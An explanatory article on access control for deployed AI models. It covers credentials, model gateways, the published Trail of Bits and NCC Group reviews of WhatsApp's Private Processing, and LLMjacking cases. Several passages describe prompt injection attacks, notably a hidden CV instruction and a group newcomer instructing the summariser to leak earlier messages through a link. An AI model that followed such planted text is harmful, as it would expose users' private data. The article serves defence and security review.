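# Identity and access management for AI models and the security review of deployed systems

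## What a deployed AI model consists of and how access to it is controlled

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of rules and systems an organisation uses to identify who or what is making a request and decide what that party may do. Long before language models existed, companies used it to control who could open a file or move money. For an AI model, IAM controls who may send it questions, copy it or change it, and who may use the accounts through which it reaches other systems.

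A trained model is a set of files that hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model without going through its owner. To deploy it, a company loads the weights onto servers and opens an endpoint, a network address where the running model accepts requests and returns answers. The company that makes or hosts the model is the provider. The deployer builds the model into a product or an organisation's work. One company can be both provider and deployer.

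Security engineers use the word principal for any person, program or machine that can hold permissions. A credential is whatever proves a principal's identity, such as a password, a certificate or an API key. An API key is a secret string that lets any program holding it call an endpoint at the key owner's expense. Authentication checks who a principal is, and authorisation decides what that principal may do. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, authentication supplies a verifiable "who", without which no authorisation decision can start. A customer who signs in to a shop's website with the right password has authenticated, but the site must still decide what they may see, and it should not show them another customer's orders.

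### One request, from the customer to the weights

When a signed-in customer asks an online shop's support chatbot where a parcel is, the chatbot application first checks the customer's session token. This is a temporary credential that the website gave the browser, which sends it with each message.

The application then needs its own credential, a key, to call the model. Anthropic's *Authentication*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, advises keeping this key on the company's own servers, because anyone who uses a webpage can read a key in the page's code.

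A login on a web page does not protect a model that the browser contacts directly. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech-recognition prototype for Kikuyu and Dholuo in which the server checked the user's session before releasing the application and its settings. The browser then opened a separate streaming connection to the model, which the session check did not cover. Any signed-in user could find the address of that connection in the browser's network requests. The paper recommends a short-lived token, valid only for the streaming service, and an access check at the model's endpoint.

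Large companies often put a gateway between their applications and the models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the one at PayPal. As of September 2026, it served more than 12,000 developers and carried roughly 200 billion tokens a day to more than 100 models. (These tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, not access tokens.) Each caller presents an internal credential, which can be a developer's personal access token, a credential bound to a registered application, or a signed token that names a user who signed in through the company's sign-on system. The gateway authenticates the caller, reads from the request which model the caller wants, and checks whether policy permits it. It fetches the credential that the outside vendor requires only after the policy check. It then checks rate and spending limits and forwards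 the request.

The caller never sees the vendor's key, so a leaked application configuration does not expose it. A request for a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as a request for a model that does not exist, so callers cannot use the replies to discover restricted models. The gateway rejects requests if the service that makes these decisions fails, but traffic continues if only the measuring service fails. In a benchmark against a simulated model, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, so latency is a weak reason to skip the checks.

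An outside vendor checks the credential that the gateway attached when the request reaches its endpoint. If a company runs the model itself, the request goes to the serving software, the program that holds the weights in the memory of graphics processors and computes the answer. PayPal uses vLLM, an open-source serving program, among others. There are fewer checks at this level. When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, the traffic between them is insecure by default, and vLLM's *Security* guide tells operators to put those machines on an isolated network. Access to that network then serves as the credential. The serving software needs permission to fetch the weight files from storage when it starts, normally through an identity that belongs to the machine or the program. Once the weights are in memory, there is usually no further check, and a program with full control of the machine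 can read them.

To answer the question about the parcel, the model needs the shop's order records. It writes a structured request for a tool, a function that the application makes available, and the application runs the lookup. The order database checks another credential, which belongs either to the application or to the customer it acts for. Red Hat, a software company, recommends two separate authorisation checks, one in the application before it runs the tool and one in the tool itself, neither of which relies on the model's interpretation of the request. In October 2025, common practice still fell short of this advice. South noted that developers often wrote their own arrangements for a tool server to sign in to the final system for an agent, because the leading protocol had not fully standardised that step.

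The exchange also leaves records. PayPal's gateway writes a usage record that includes the price and names the calling user or application, and many deployers keep the text of conversations. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on model-sharing platforms, approves of Hugging Face's practice of showing an application's runtime logs only to its developers, since logs may contain sensitive data from many users. Someone with access to the logs might read all of that data without being able to sign in as any of those users.

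### Identities, roles and tokens

People usually prove who they are with more than a password. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Glossary* of digital identity defines multifactor authentication as requiring more than one of three distinct types of proof: something you know, something you have and something you are. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to sign in. Single sign-on lets a person use one account, with its proofs, to open many applications. A company that uses it can cut off a departing employee's access to most systems in one place, but someone who steals a sign-on session can also get into many applications.

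NIST's guidelines use the word "subject" only for natural persons, but most requests to a model come from programs. A service account is an identity that belongs to a program. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* warns that a service account's key can be worth more to an intruder than a password, because service accounts face no additional sign-in checks, such as confirming a login on a phone. By default, keys that Google Cloud customers create and download stay valid until someone deletes them.

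When an API key stops working depends on who or what owns it. At Anthropic, a personal key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation, and a service account key stops working when an administrator archives the service account. An older type of key belongs only to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, and keeps working after the person who created it leaves. Anthropic now advises against using this older type for new work.

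Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "may send requests to models and read files", and assign the roles to people or groups. In the system OpenAI documents for its customers, a person can hold several roles and gets every permission that any of them grants, so adding a narrow role doesn't restrict someone who still holds a broad one. Changes can take up to 30 minutes to spread, so a person may keep a permission for that long after an administrator removes it. Permissions should follow the rule of least privilege, under which each principal gets only the permissions its work needs, for only as long as it needs them. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* entry covers both users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include the chatbot.

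How long a credential lasts matters as much as how much access it gives. NIST distinguishes secrets that help an attacker only for a limited time from secrets that allow impersonation until someone resets them. An API key with no expiry date is the second kind. Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials because an intruder who has been removed from a compromised machine can keep using copied tokens from another machine.

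Programs can get such credentials without storing any key for the model. The method is called workload identity federation, and Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* sets out the exchange:

1. An administrator writes a rule that ties an outside identity, such as a program's account at a cloud company, to a service account on the model platform.
2. The program presents a signed identity token from the cloud company.
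3. The platform verifies the signature and compares the token's contents with the rule.
4. The platform issues a short-lived access token, limited to the roles of the service account.

Anthropic acknowledges that this is only as strong as the identity system behind it, because a long-lived secret that can be used to obtain identity tokens brings back the old problem. Expiry can also cause an outage if a key lapses unnoticed, so Google Cloud advises against setting expiry dates on service account keys in production. It prefers that customers replace the keys regularly or, better still, avoid them altogether.

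### A support chatbot and its permissions

Suppose the shop runs a model on its own servers, so that it has weights to protect. The configuration consists of the standing instructions that the application sends with every question, the list of tools and the usage limits. A deployment pipeline, an automated program, installs new versions of everything. Under least privilege the permissions might look like this:

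| Principal | Endpoint | Weights | Conversation logs | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Only through the chatbot, after signing in | None | Own conversations | None |
| Application's service account | Send requests | None | Add entries, not read old ones | Read |
| Engineer | Send requests in a test environment | None | Selected conversations, for a limited time, to trace a fault | Propose changes for a colleague to approve |
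| Deployment pipeline | Send a few test requests after each release | Read the approved version and install it | None | Install approved changes |
| Outside contractor | Send requests in a test environment | None | None | Read, for one project |

The contractor's row follows OpenAI's advice to give contractors no organisation-wide role and only narrow roles in particular projects. The application's row gives it no access to the model's files. Although the application uses the model all day, it needs only answers, which the serving software can supply.

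One excessive permission can bypass several of the table's restrictions at once. Suppose the shop rents its servers from Google Cloud and gives the engineer the broad Editor role to save time. An Editor cannot change anyone's permissions but, Google Cloud warns, can create new keys for the project's existing service accounts. The engineer, or an intruder on the engineer's laptop, could make a key for the pipeline's account, sign in as the pipeline and download the weights, even though the engineer's row in the table would still show "None". Google Cloud recommends narrower roles, or a policy that blocks key creation.

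A shop that rents its model from a provider has no weights to lose, but it can make a similar mistake by accepting a default. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a new key under a user's own name carries full permissions unless the user selects a narrower setting. If an engineer who is an ordinary member of the project pastes such a key into the chatbot's settings, the chatbot can retrieve stored files and message threads, start fine-tuning jobs (further training of a model) and create prompts, none of which it needs to do. OpenAI's *Manage service accounts with Terraform* describes a narrower alternative, a service account whose only permission is to create responses. Someone who stole that account's key could run up a bill but do little else.

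### Five kinds of unauthorised access

Intruders want different things from such a system, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about the next.

Some attackers only want to use the model, either with a stolen key or through an endpoint that doesn't require one. This costs the owner more than unauthorised visits to an ordinary website, because each query to a large model occupies expensive hardware, while an extra page view costs almost nothing. PayPal's gateway computes the cost of a request as Σ nₖpₖ, where nₖ is the number of tokens of type k (input, output and so on) and pₖ is the price of one such token. If a key is stolen, its owner is charged for however many tokens the thief uses. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists spend limits among the access controls that Anthropic documents. These limits cap the loss, but the stolen key keeps working until the cap is reached.

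Copying the weights is more serious than stealing a key, because one set of files contains the whole model. An owner can cancel a stolen key in a minute but cannot cancel a stolen copy, which the thief can run on their own hardware without the owner's gateway, logs or spending limits. RAND, a research organisation, lists the usual protections: encryption in storage and in transit, role-based access, secure servers instead of local devices, and isolation of the storage from outside systems. This encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because conventional serving software must decrypt them to compute with them.

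A rival can also imitate a model without access to its files, by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. RAND lists model extraction and model theft among the threats that encrypted weights mitigate, but encryption cannot stop imitation by query. The imitator may hold a valid, paid-for key, and the access rules may permit each request. The provider forbids the purpose of the requests, but checking a single request does not reveal that purpose.

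An intruder with write access could alter the model without taking anything. They could replace the weights, train the model further or rewrite its standing instructions, and the chatbot would continue to answer, but differently. Secrecy does not prevent such changes, and even a model whose weights are public needs protection against them. RAND recommends checksums and digital signatures, which let the operator confirm that the files on the server are the ones it approved.

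The last kind of intruder wants to use the credentials available to the model. The support chatbot can look up orders, and perhaps issue refunds, because the application holds credentials for those systems and acts on what the model writes. An outsider can try to exploit this access through prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the injection direct when the attacker adds instructions to the user's input, and indirect when the attacker puts them in a web page, document or other outside material that the system later retrieves. The Record, a security news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview.

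Prompt injection can work without a leaked password or key. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains that developers try to mark some text as instruction and some as data, but the underlying technology does not inherently distinguish the two. The centre suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. On that view, the dependable control lies outside the model. If the order database accepts only a token limited to the signed-in customer's own orders, a successful injection in that customer's session can reach only those orders. If the application instead uses one account that can read every order, the injection may reach them all.

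### What a security review examines

A security review examines a system's design, code, configuration and running behaviour against stated threats, within a set scope, and produces graded findings. Reviewers work from a threat model, a written account of what the system must protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. People who test a model's answers instead send it prompts and judge the output, for instance whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice or promises refunds that the shop does not offer. Red Hat describes the difference as asking whether the model followed the policy versus whether the system enforced it. For example, vLLM's optional API key protects only some of the server's network addresses, and its developers tell operators to place the server behind a proxy that exposes only chosen ones. Testing the chatbot's answers would not reveal the unprotected addresses,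 but a reviewer would find them by comparing the server's configuration with the threat model. Both groups examine prompt injection. Testers can measure how often the model obeys a planted instruction, and reviewers establish what the application's credentials would then let it do.

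## A published security review: WhatsApp's private AI processing

In 2025, two security companies reviewed Private Processing, an AI system that summarises WhatsApp messages. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, hired both companies before the launch, and both reports are public. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) and rated 8 of them high severity. NCC Group reported 21 issues in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) and rated none above medium.

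### How a phone decides to trust a server

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. Summarizing unread messages requires a large language model, which normally runs on a company's servers and needs readable text. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing as a way to produce summaries without anyone at Meta being able to read the messages. When a user asks for a summary, the phone sends the chosen messages to a model on Meta's servers (Llama 3 8B Instruct at the time of the reviews), and another model checks the summary before the server sends it to the phone.

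The servers use confidential computing, hardware that keeps a running program's memory unreadable to whoever operates the machine. The model runs inside a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a physical host. AMD's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's software cannot obtain, and NVIDIA's graphics processors extend this protection to the model's calculations. Engineers call this protected space a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Here the hardware protects messages from the server's operator, but it can also protect a model's weights.

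Encrypted memory does not tell the phone which program is using it. Meta could run a program there that copied every message into a log. The phone therefore demands attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which code a machine is running. In outline:

1. The protected machine generates a pair of keys for encrypted connections.
2. A small security processor inside the AMD chip signs a report. The report contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the software that the machine started with, and a hash of the machine's new public key.
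3. The phone checks the signature by following a chain of certificates back to AMD's root key, which the app carries.
4. The phone checks that Cloudflare, a separate internet company, has signed the same software fingerprint for a public log. Meta promised to publish the software images themselves, so that researchers could inspect what the log lists.
5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the holder of the machine's private key can read them. If anything fails, it closes the connection.

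This reverses the usual roles in access control. In the shop's chatbot, the customer had to prove who they were to the server. Here the server is the principal that must authenticate, and the attestation report is its credential. The phone makes the authorisation decision, allowing a machine to receive the messages if it is running a listed program. An administrator's password doesn't help a machine pass this check, because the result depends on the program the machine is running, not on who operates it.

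The user also has to authenticate, but without giving a name. Meta's servers issue each phone a limited number of anonymous tokens, which show that a request comes from a real WhatsApp account without showing which one. The request then travels through a relay that belongs to Fastly, another internet company. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address. If Meta could tell users apart, a dishonest employee could send only one person's messages to a machine they had tampered with.

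### Scope and threat model

Meta gave NCC Group seven assurances to evaluate, including that nobody at Meta can read user data and that the service keeps none of it afterwards. Hess and colleagues worked from a list of questions, including whether Meta's engineers could use their privileged access to defeat the privacy guarantees. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the work in February 2025: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) records 115 person-days of work, spread over the first half of the year and across teams for cryptography, hardware and AI. At five working days a week, that is nearly twice the time Trail of Bits spent on its main review.

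Before testing the system, Hess and colleagues studied its design. They read Meta's documents, questioned its engineers and divided the system into components and trust zones. A trust zone is a group of components with a shared purpose and similar sensitivity, and the system should control whatever crosses from one zone to another. The most important border in this system is inside a single server, between the host, which Meta's engineers administer, and the protected machine running on it, which must keep those engineers out. Anything the host passes to the protected machine, even a settings file, may therefore be malicious.

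The team then listed the people who might attack the system and what each could reach. Meta's engineers and contractors came first, since they can change code, run the build systems and enter the data centres. Fastly's staff can watch patterns in encrypted traffic, and Cloudflare's staff can sign software fingerprints. The team used these lists to write threat scenarios, each linking an attacker to an action and the components it affects. In one, an outsider steals the credentials of an employee who may deploy code. In another, an engineer builds and deploys a malicious software image.

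Scenarios outside the scope of Trail of Bits' review included collusion between Fastly or Cloudflare and someone at Meta, the compromise of AMD's root key, and physical tampering with chips in Meta's data centres. Hess and colleagues still explain, in an informational finding, how Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite the history of the public log. In an appendix, they describe physical attacks and recommend defences such as tamper-evident seals. Prompt injection by WhatsApp users was also out of scope, although Meta's public threat model lists it as a danger. The report barely covers it, but NCC Group did examine it.

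Collusion is a harder problem because no code review can rule it out. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Fastly and Cloudflare have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. In their view, the users' last protection is that either company would damage its reputation if it were caught helping in an attack.

### Testing, grading and retesting

Trail of Bits had the source code, the documents and access to deployed machines. Its consultants read the iPhone and Android apps and the server configuration. They also started protected machines under deliberately altered host software, and fuzzed the connections between host and protected machine by automatically feeding them malformed data. NCC Group mainly read source code, but also ran some tests in development environments.

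One fault shows why reviewers run a system as well as read its code. Before the main service starts, a separate program should check the model files and prompts against their logged fingerprints. When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that it no longer matched, the checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. A line in the configuration should have made the service depend on the check, but Meta's build tools ignored it. Meta added a working dependency, and a retest confirmed that a failed check now prevents the service from starting.

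Trail of Bits rated each finding separately for severity and for how difficult it would be to exploit. A high-severity flaw could affect many users and have serious legal, financial or reputational consequences. High difficulty means an attacker would need privileged access, complex technical knowledge or further weaknesses. Of the 28 findings, 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational (points of good practice that pose no immediate risk). NCC Group combined severity, difficulty and other factors into one risk score, and rated 3 findings medium, 14 low and 4 informational.

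Meta then made fixes, and the reviewers checked them. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days on its check in April and May 2025, looking only at the areas Meta had changed. Its final report listed 16 issues as resolved, 4 as partly resolved and 8 as unresolved. NCC Group listed 16 as fixed and 1 as not fixed, and recorded that Meta had accepted the risk of the other 4.

### From cause to repair

Nothing tied an attestation report to the connection in which the phone received it. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could copy its private key and report, then impersonate that machine from other hardware. Hess and colleagues describe how dishonest engineers might do this by buying an AMD chip, running the genuine WhatsApp software on it, extracting the key in private and installing an interceptor inside Meta's network. Physical attacks on these chips are often noisy and unreliable,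 so they are hard to carry out on a working server day after day, but this attack had to succeed only once. The stolen report would then have worked from any machine for as long as phones accepted it, like an API key with no expiry date.

To fix this, Meta used a random number that the phone already sends at the start of each encrypted connection. The server must now obtain a report that includes that number, and the phone rejects any other. A stolen report contains an old number, so a thief can't reuse it in a new connection. NCC Group had also found a different problem related to the same weakness. The protected machine replaced its keys every five minutes, but the certificates it issued for them stayed valid for a year. Meta cut the validity to ten minutes, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key.

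Another high-severity flaw let an insider run code that the fingerprint did not cover. The host gave each protected machine a disk of settings, which the machine loaded after the chip took its measurement. One file set environment variables, named values that programs read when they start, and certain variables can make a program load additional code. Someone with access to the host could have used that file to run their own software inside the protected machine with full privileges. The phone would still have received a valid attestation and sent the messages. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variable names, and values of at most 50 characters made up of letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* draws the general rule that developers should either measure data or treat it as hostile.

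The app required a minimum version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software, because AMD fixes security holes through firmware updates. But the app took the version number from the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, so an attacker who controlled the firmware could report a newer version than the one running. AMD also records the version in the certificate for the chip's signing key, and the firmware cannot change that certificate. The app now compares the two version numbers.

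The last example is Hess and colleagues' simplified version of the anonymous token protocol, which uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily add these points together but cannot easily work backward from the result. The server has a secret number *s* and a public key *Y* = *sG*, where *G* is a fixed public point.

1. The phone picks a random string *x*, converts it to a point *H*(*x*), picks a random number *r* and sends *B* = *H*(*x*) + *rG*. The term *rG* hides *H*(*x*) from the server.
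2. The server returns *S* = *sB*.
3. The phone computes *T* = *S* − *rY*. Because *S* = *sH*(*x*) + *rsG* and *rY* = *rsG*, the result is *T* = *sH*(*x*).
4. Later the phone sends *x* and a hash of *x* and *T* through the relay. The server computes *sH*(*x*) for itself and compares. It has never seen *x* before, so it cannot tell which phone the token went to.

The phone had no way to check that the server had multiplied by *s* in the second step, so the server could send one chosen user a random point instead. That user's token would fail later, and the failure would identify them. Meta also supplied the encryption keys that phones used for requests through the relay, so it could identify a user by giving them a key that nobody else had. The server now sends a proof that it used the same *s* throughout, and the app rejects a token without one. Phones now fetch the public keys from Fastly,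 so Meta can no longer give one user a different key.

### What Meta did not fully repair

Two of the eight high-severity findings remained only partly resolved. The app accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it. Signing keys from compromised AMD chips were freely available online, and AMD still issued certificates for those chips. An insider could therefore have signed a false attestation with a published key without touching Meta's guarded servers. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta certify its own chips or put a list of approved ones in the app. Meta instead began recording its chips' certificates in a Cloudflare log and watching for unexpected hardware changes. It told the reviewers that this was sufficient protection and that a future design would fully resolve the issue. Hess and colleagues disagreed that the protection was sufficient, because an outsider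 reading the log cannot tell whether a listed chip is sound.

The other partly resolved finding concerns the limits of fingerprints, which identify a program but do not show what it does. Researchers can inspect the published image, but it contains compiled code, where changing a single instruction might add a back door. If the build were reproducible, anyone could compile the public source code and check that the fingerprint matched. Meta's images were not reproducible, and its staff had compiled one essential component by hand. Hess and colleagues believed that one engineer could have planted malicious code that even Meta's other security engineers would probably never discover. Meta introduced automatic builds from recorded sources, which strengthens its internal checks, but the images were still not fully reproducible as of the final report.

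Meta promised in its announcement that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. They can examine much of it, but they cannot yet confirm from source code alone that the running system is safe. Only outside reviewers who sign confidentiality agreements can examine the model's weights and prompts.

All eight unresolved findings were rated low severity or informational. One was that encryption hides the text of a summary but not its length, so a doctored model could give unusually long answers whenever certain keywords appeared, and someone watching the network could pick those answers out. Meta agreed that the impact was low and promised further hardening. Another was that a hostile host might infer words from the pattern in which the system looks up pieces of text in memory. Trail of Bits did not attempt that attack, and Meta said it would follow the research.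 Meta also kept an older version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, with a known low-severity flaw. It said that the latest version slowed the system considerably and that it knew of no relevant way to exploit the flaw.

The Trail of Bits report is inconsistent about whether one finding was resolved. The fingerprints of private files ignored the file names, so an engineer could rename files without changing the logged value. The executive summary lists this as resolved, but the detailed table and Meta's reply treat it as unresolved. Meta argued that the private files could not run code, and it had already stopped loading models in a format that could carry hidden programs. This makes renaming less dangerous, but it is still possible.

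### Where the two teams differed

At least seven flaws appear in both reports, and the grades often disagree.

| Flaw | Hess and colleagues (Trail of Bits) | Bakos Lang and colleagues (NCC Group) |
|---|---|---|
| App trusted the firmware's own version number | High | Low |
| Any AMD chip could attest, not only Meta's | High | Low |
| Host supplied settings outside the measurement | High | Low |
| App did not check which log or type of machine a proof belonged to | High | Low |
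| Meta supplied the keys for relayed requests | Medium | Medium |
| Length of a response was visible | Low | Informational |
| Old software images remained acceptable | Informational | Medium |

The scoring methods explain part of the difference in ratings. For the firmware flaw, Trail of Bits reported high severity and high difficulty as separate ratings. NCC Group combined high impact and low exploitability into a single rating of low risk. A reader who compared only the headline ratings would miss that the teams largely agreed about the facts.

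Bakos Lang and colleagues also had a different attacker in mind from Trail of Bits. They point out that someone with a stolen AMD key would still have to get past the outer layer of encryption, which only Meta's gateway can remove, so the attack requires a breach of Meta's infrastructure. That is a real obstacle for an outsider, but much less of one for a Meta engineer who already works inside that infrastructure, the attacker Trail of Bits mainly considered.

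The two teams disagreed about the risk from the settings file. NCC Group looked at the network addresses in the file, judged that someone could alter them unnoticed and rated the impact low. Trail of Bits worked out that an attacker could use the same file to run their own code. Both teams also described an attacker who brings back an old software image with a known vulnerability, but only NCC Group treated this as one of its most notable findings.

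Each team also reported flaws that the other did not list. Trail of Bits found that the host could supply false descriptions of hardware devices to gain access to protected memory, and that the system never checked attestations from the NVIDIA graphics processors. It rated both flaws high severity. NCC Group found that the host could attach a working network card to the protected machine, which could let data leave. It also found that the app verified Cloudflare's proof if a server sent one but continued if the server sent none. A comment in the code already noted that this exception had to be removed. Meta fixed all four flaws. A finding missing from one report is not necessarily an oversight, because the code was changing and the teams examined it on different days.

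NCC Group's AI specialists also found a way to misuse the summaries. Someone who joins a WhatsApp group late cannot see earlier messages, but the model can if another member asks for a summary. The newcomer could post an instruction, known as a prompt injection, telling the model to put earlier messages into a web link. If the other member tapped the link, the messages would go to the newcomer's server. Meta responded by making links in summaries impossible to tap. It did not try to make the model immune to such instructions. Bakos Lang and colleagues advise against relying on such immunity because they regard all language models of the time as open to manipulation. They did not consider prompt injection a serious risk to this service, because the model has no access to sensitive functions and can only return text.

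### The Comet audit

An assistant that can act needs a different kind of test. Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in assistant that can read pages and carry out tasks for the user. When Trail of Bits audited Comet, it tested the assistant with hostile input, which it had left out of its WhatsApp review.

The two kinds of work produce different evidence. If code fails to check a firmware version, reviewers can point to where the check is missing and, after the repair, confirm that it is there. A hostile web page that misleads an assistant proves that the assistant can fail, but a page that does not mislead it proves much less, since different wording might work. For the same reason, a repair that blocks the tested wording may not stop the attack.

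A successful injection could also cause different harm in a browser assistant than in WhatsApp's summariser. The summariser receives a batch of messages and returns text, so removing links was enough to close the route that NCC Group found. A browser assistant reads pages written by strangers and may act on websites where the user is signed in, so an injection could reach those accounts. Attestation would not prevent this, because the assistant would still be running the approved code while it followed a stranger's instructions.

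### How far the results reach

Meta chose the reviewers, agreed the scope with them and supplied much of the information. Both teams acknowledge the resulting limits. Hess and colleagues warn readers not to treat their findings as a complete list, and Bakos Lang and colleagues write that no such review could be exhaustive even with more time. Neither review covered the internal workings of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, although the system's privacy depends on all four. Trail of Bits later drew attention to newly published physical attacks on AMD's platform, a type of attack that its review had not tested.

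A review also describes a system only at one point in time. NCC Group read the code as it was when the work began and cautioned that the launched version might differ. On 10 April 2025, NCC Group found that the app accepted a proof for up to 90 days, whatever type of software the proof covered. Trail of Bits, which began checking repairs on 23 April, reported a limit of three weeks for proofs covering the images of protected machines. Meta may have tightened the rule in between, but neither report explains the difference.

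Both reviewers judged the system favourably overall. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or kept them afterwards, and it attributed the flaws to implementation rather than to the idea of confidential computing. NCC Group placed the system at the leading edge of what was then possible. These opinions carry weight because both teams had access that outsiders lack. However, NCC Group's report graded no flaw above medium, while Trail of Bits reported eight high-severity flaws in the same system, so a third team might find more.

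Hess and colleagues recommended narrower follow-up reviews, including a review of the graphics processors' attestation once Meta had finished building it. They also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a new software image and releasing it to the public. During that delay, phones may be sending messages to code that no independent researcher has been able to inspect.

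## Stolen keys and unprotected model servers

Most of the attackers in the WhatsApp reviews needed a job at Meta or access to its servers. LLMjacking, which is security researchers' term for the unauthorised use of a language model that someone else pays for, can require much less. In one form, an intruder obtains a credential, usually an API key or access to a cloud account, and runs commercial models at the owner's expense. In the other, the owner runs a model on their own server and never switched on authentication, so anyone who finds the server's address can use the model.

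A stolen key is hard to spot because it passes the provider's checks. The provider treats the thief's requests as ordinary use and bills the customer for them, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, a Polish report on a Google briefing. The customer may not learn of the theft until the invoice arrives.

### From the first case to a market

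Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the practice in May 2024. Intruders had broken into a system running a version of the website framework Laravel that had a known flaw. They took cloud credentials from it and used them to target ten model services. Sysdig concluded that they meant to sell the access to other criminals while the account's owner paid.

Those intruders used models the victim's account already had access to. Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described attackers who tried to enable models with stolen credentials, and estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $100,000 a day. Besides the price, some buyers were drawn to stolen access because a provider had banned their own accounts or because they were in countries under sanctions.

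Sellers added new models quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, and within days attackers were offering it through reverse proxies, according to Information Security Buzz's *Bad Actors Target DeepSeek In LLMJacking Attacks*. These servers pass on a customer's requests under someone else's key.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia over API keys stolen from customers of its Azure OpenAI service. In February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The trade continued, and Jamie Collier, an analyst at Google, said at the briefing Infor.pl attended that his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but that an "ecosystem" was now emerging. Sysdig's reports show that the practice was well established before then, so Collier's remark is a better guide to what Google's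 investigators had seen than to when the trade began.

### What Google's investigators found in 2026

The fullest account of these intrusions is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins. Mandiant had responded to several cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and Asia Pacific. In some, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the intruders' access.

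Most of the intruders got in with credentials stolen from cloud customers, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Some had tokens from sessions that were still open, and others had GitHub tokens or the keys of service accounts. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got into one cloud account through a misconfigured service account key. It also ran a fake portal for joining a community of model users, which tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an active access token. The group could then enter their accounts without a password or a second proof of identity. Another group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request too small to set off the victim's alerts.

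In several cases, intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never used, and the victim was billed for them. UNC6993 tried to create further keys and enable services in its victims' projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. FortiGuard Labs found the same method used on Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers Hijack AWS Account to Run Paid AI Models in LLMjacking Attack* that hackers with a leaked administrator key subscribed the account to AI models and then ran them. The administrator key let them change what the account could use, which a key limited to sending requests to one approved model would not have allowed.

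One intruder signed victims up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models. To get past request limits, the intruder kept creating and deleting service accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The intruder also watched the cloud company's billing page to see how much victims owed.

The owner of a small Polish taxi dispatch service described an attack on 10 July 2026 in a post on Google's developer forum, *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). Between 01:05 and 02:35, someone sent 1,041,183 requests to Google's Gemini models through the company's account, about 193 a second, at an average of 1.3 cents each. About a third failed, probably because they hit Google's rate limits. According to the post, Google's trust and safety team flagged the project, but Google's billing review found "no evidence of abuse". The post does not include Google's side of the dispute.

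The best-known figure from the November report concerns a supplier of stolen keys who made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. That is at least 17 calls a second, a tenth of the rate the taxi company saw. Yet Help Net Security links those calls to a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, gives the calls and the bill as separate facts. A single call can cost $2 if it sends a very long document or conversation to an expensive model. The bill may also have built up over a longer period than those eight hours.

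Later that month, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported another of Mandiant's cases, in which a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) used leaked credentials to make millions of calls in about 24 hours. Two million calls in a day would be about 23 a second. That rate would not look unusual at a large company whose own products call models all day, so a simple alarm on request volume may miss such an attack there.

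### Keys that opened more than their owners expected

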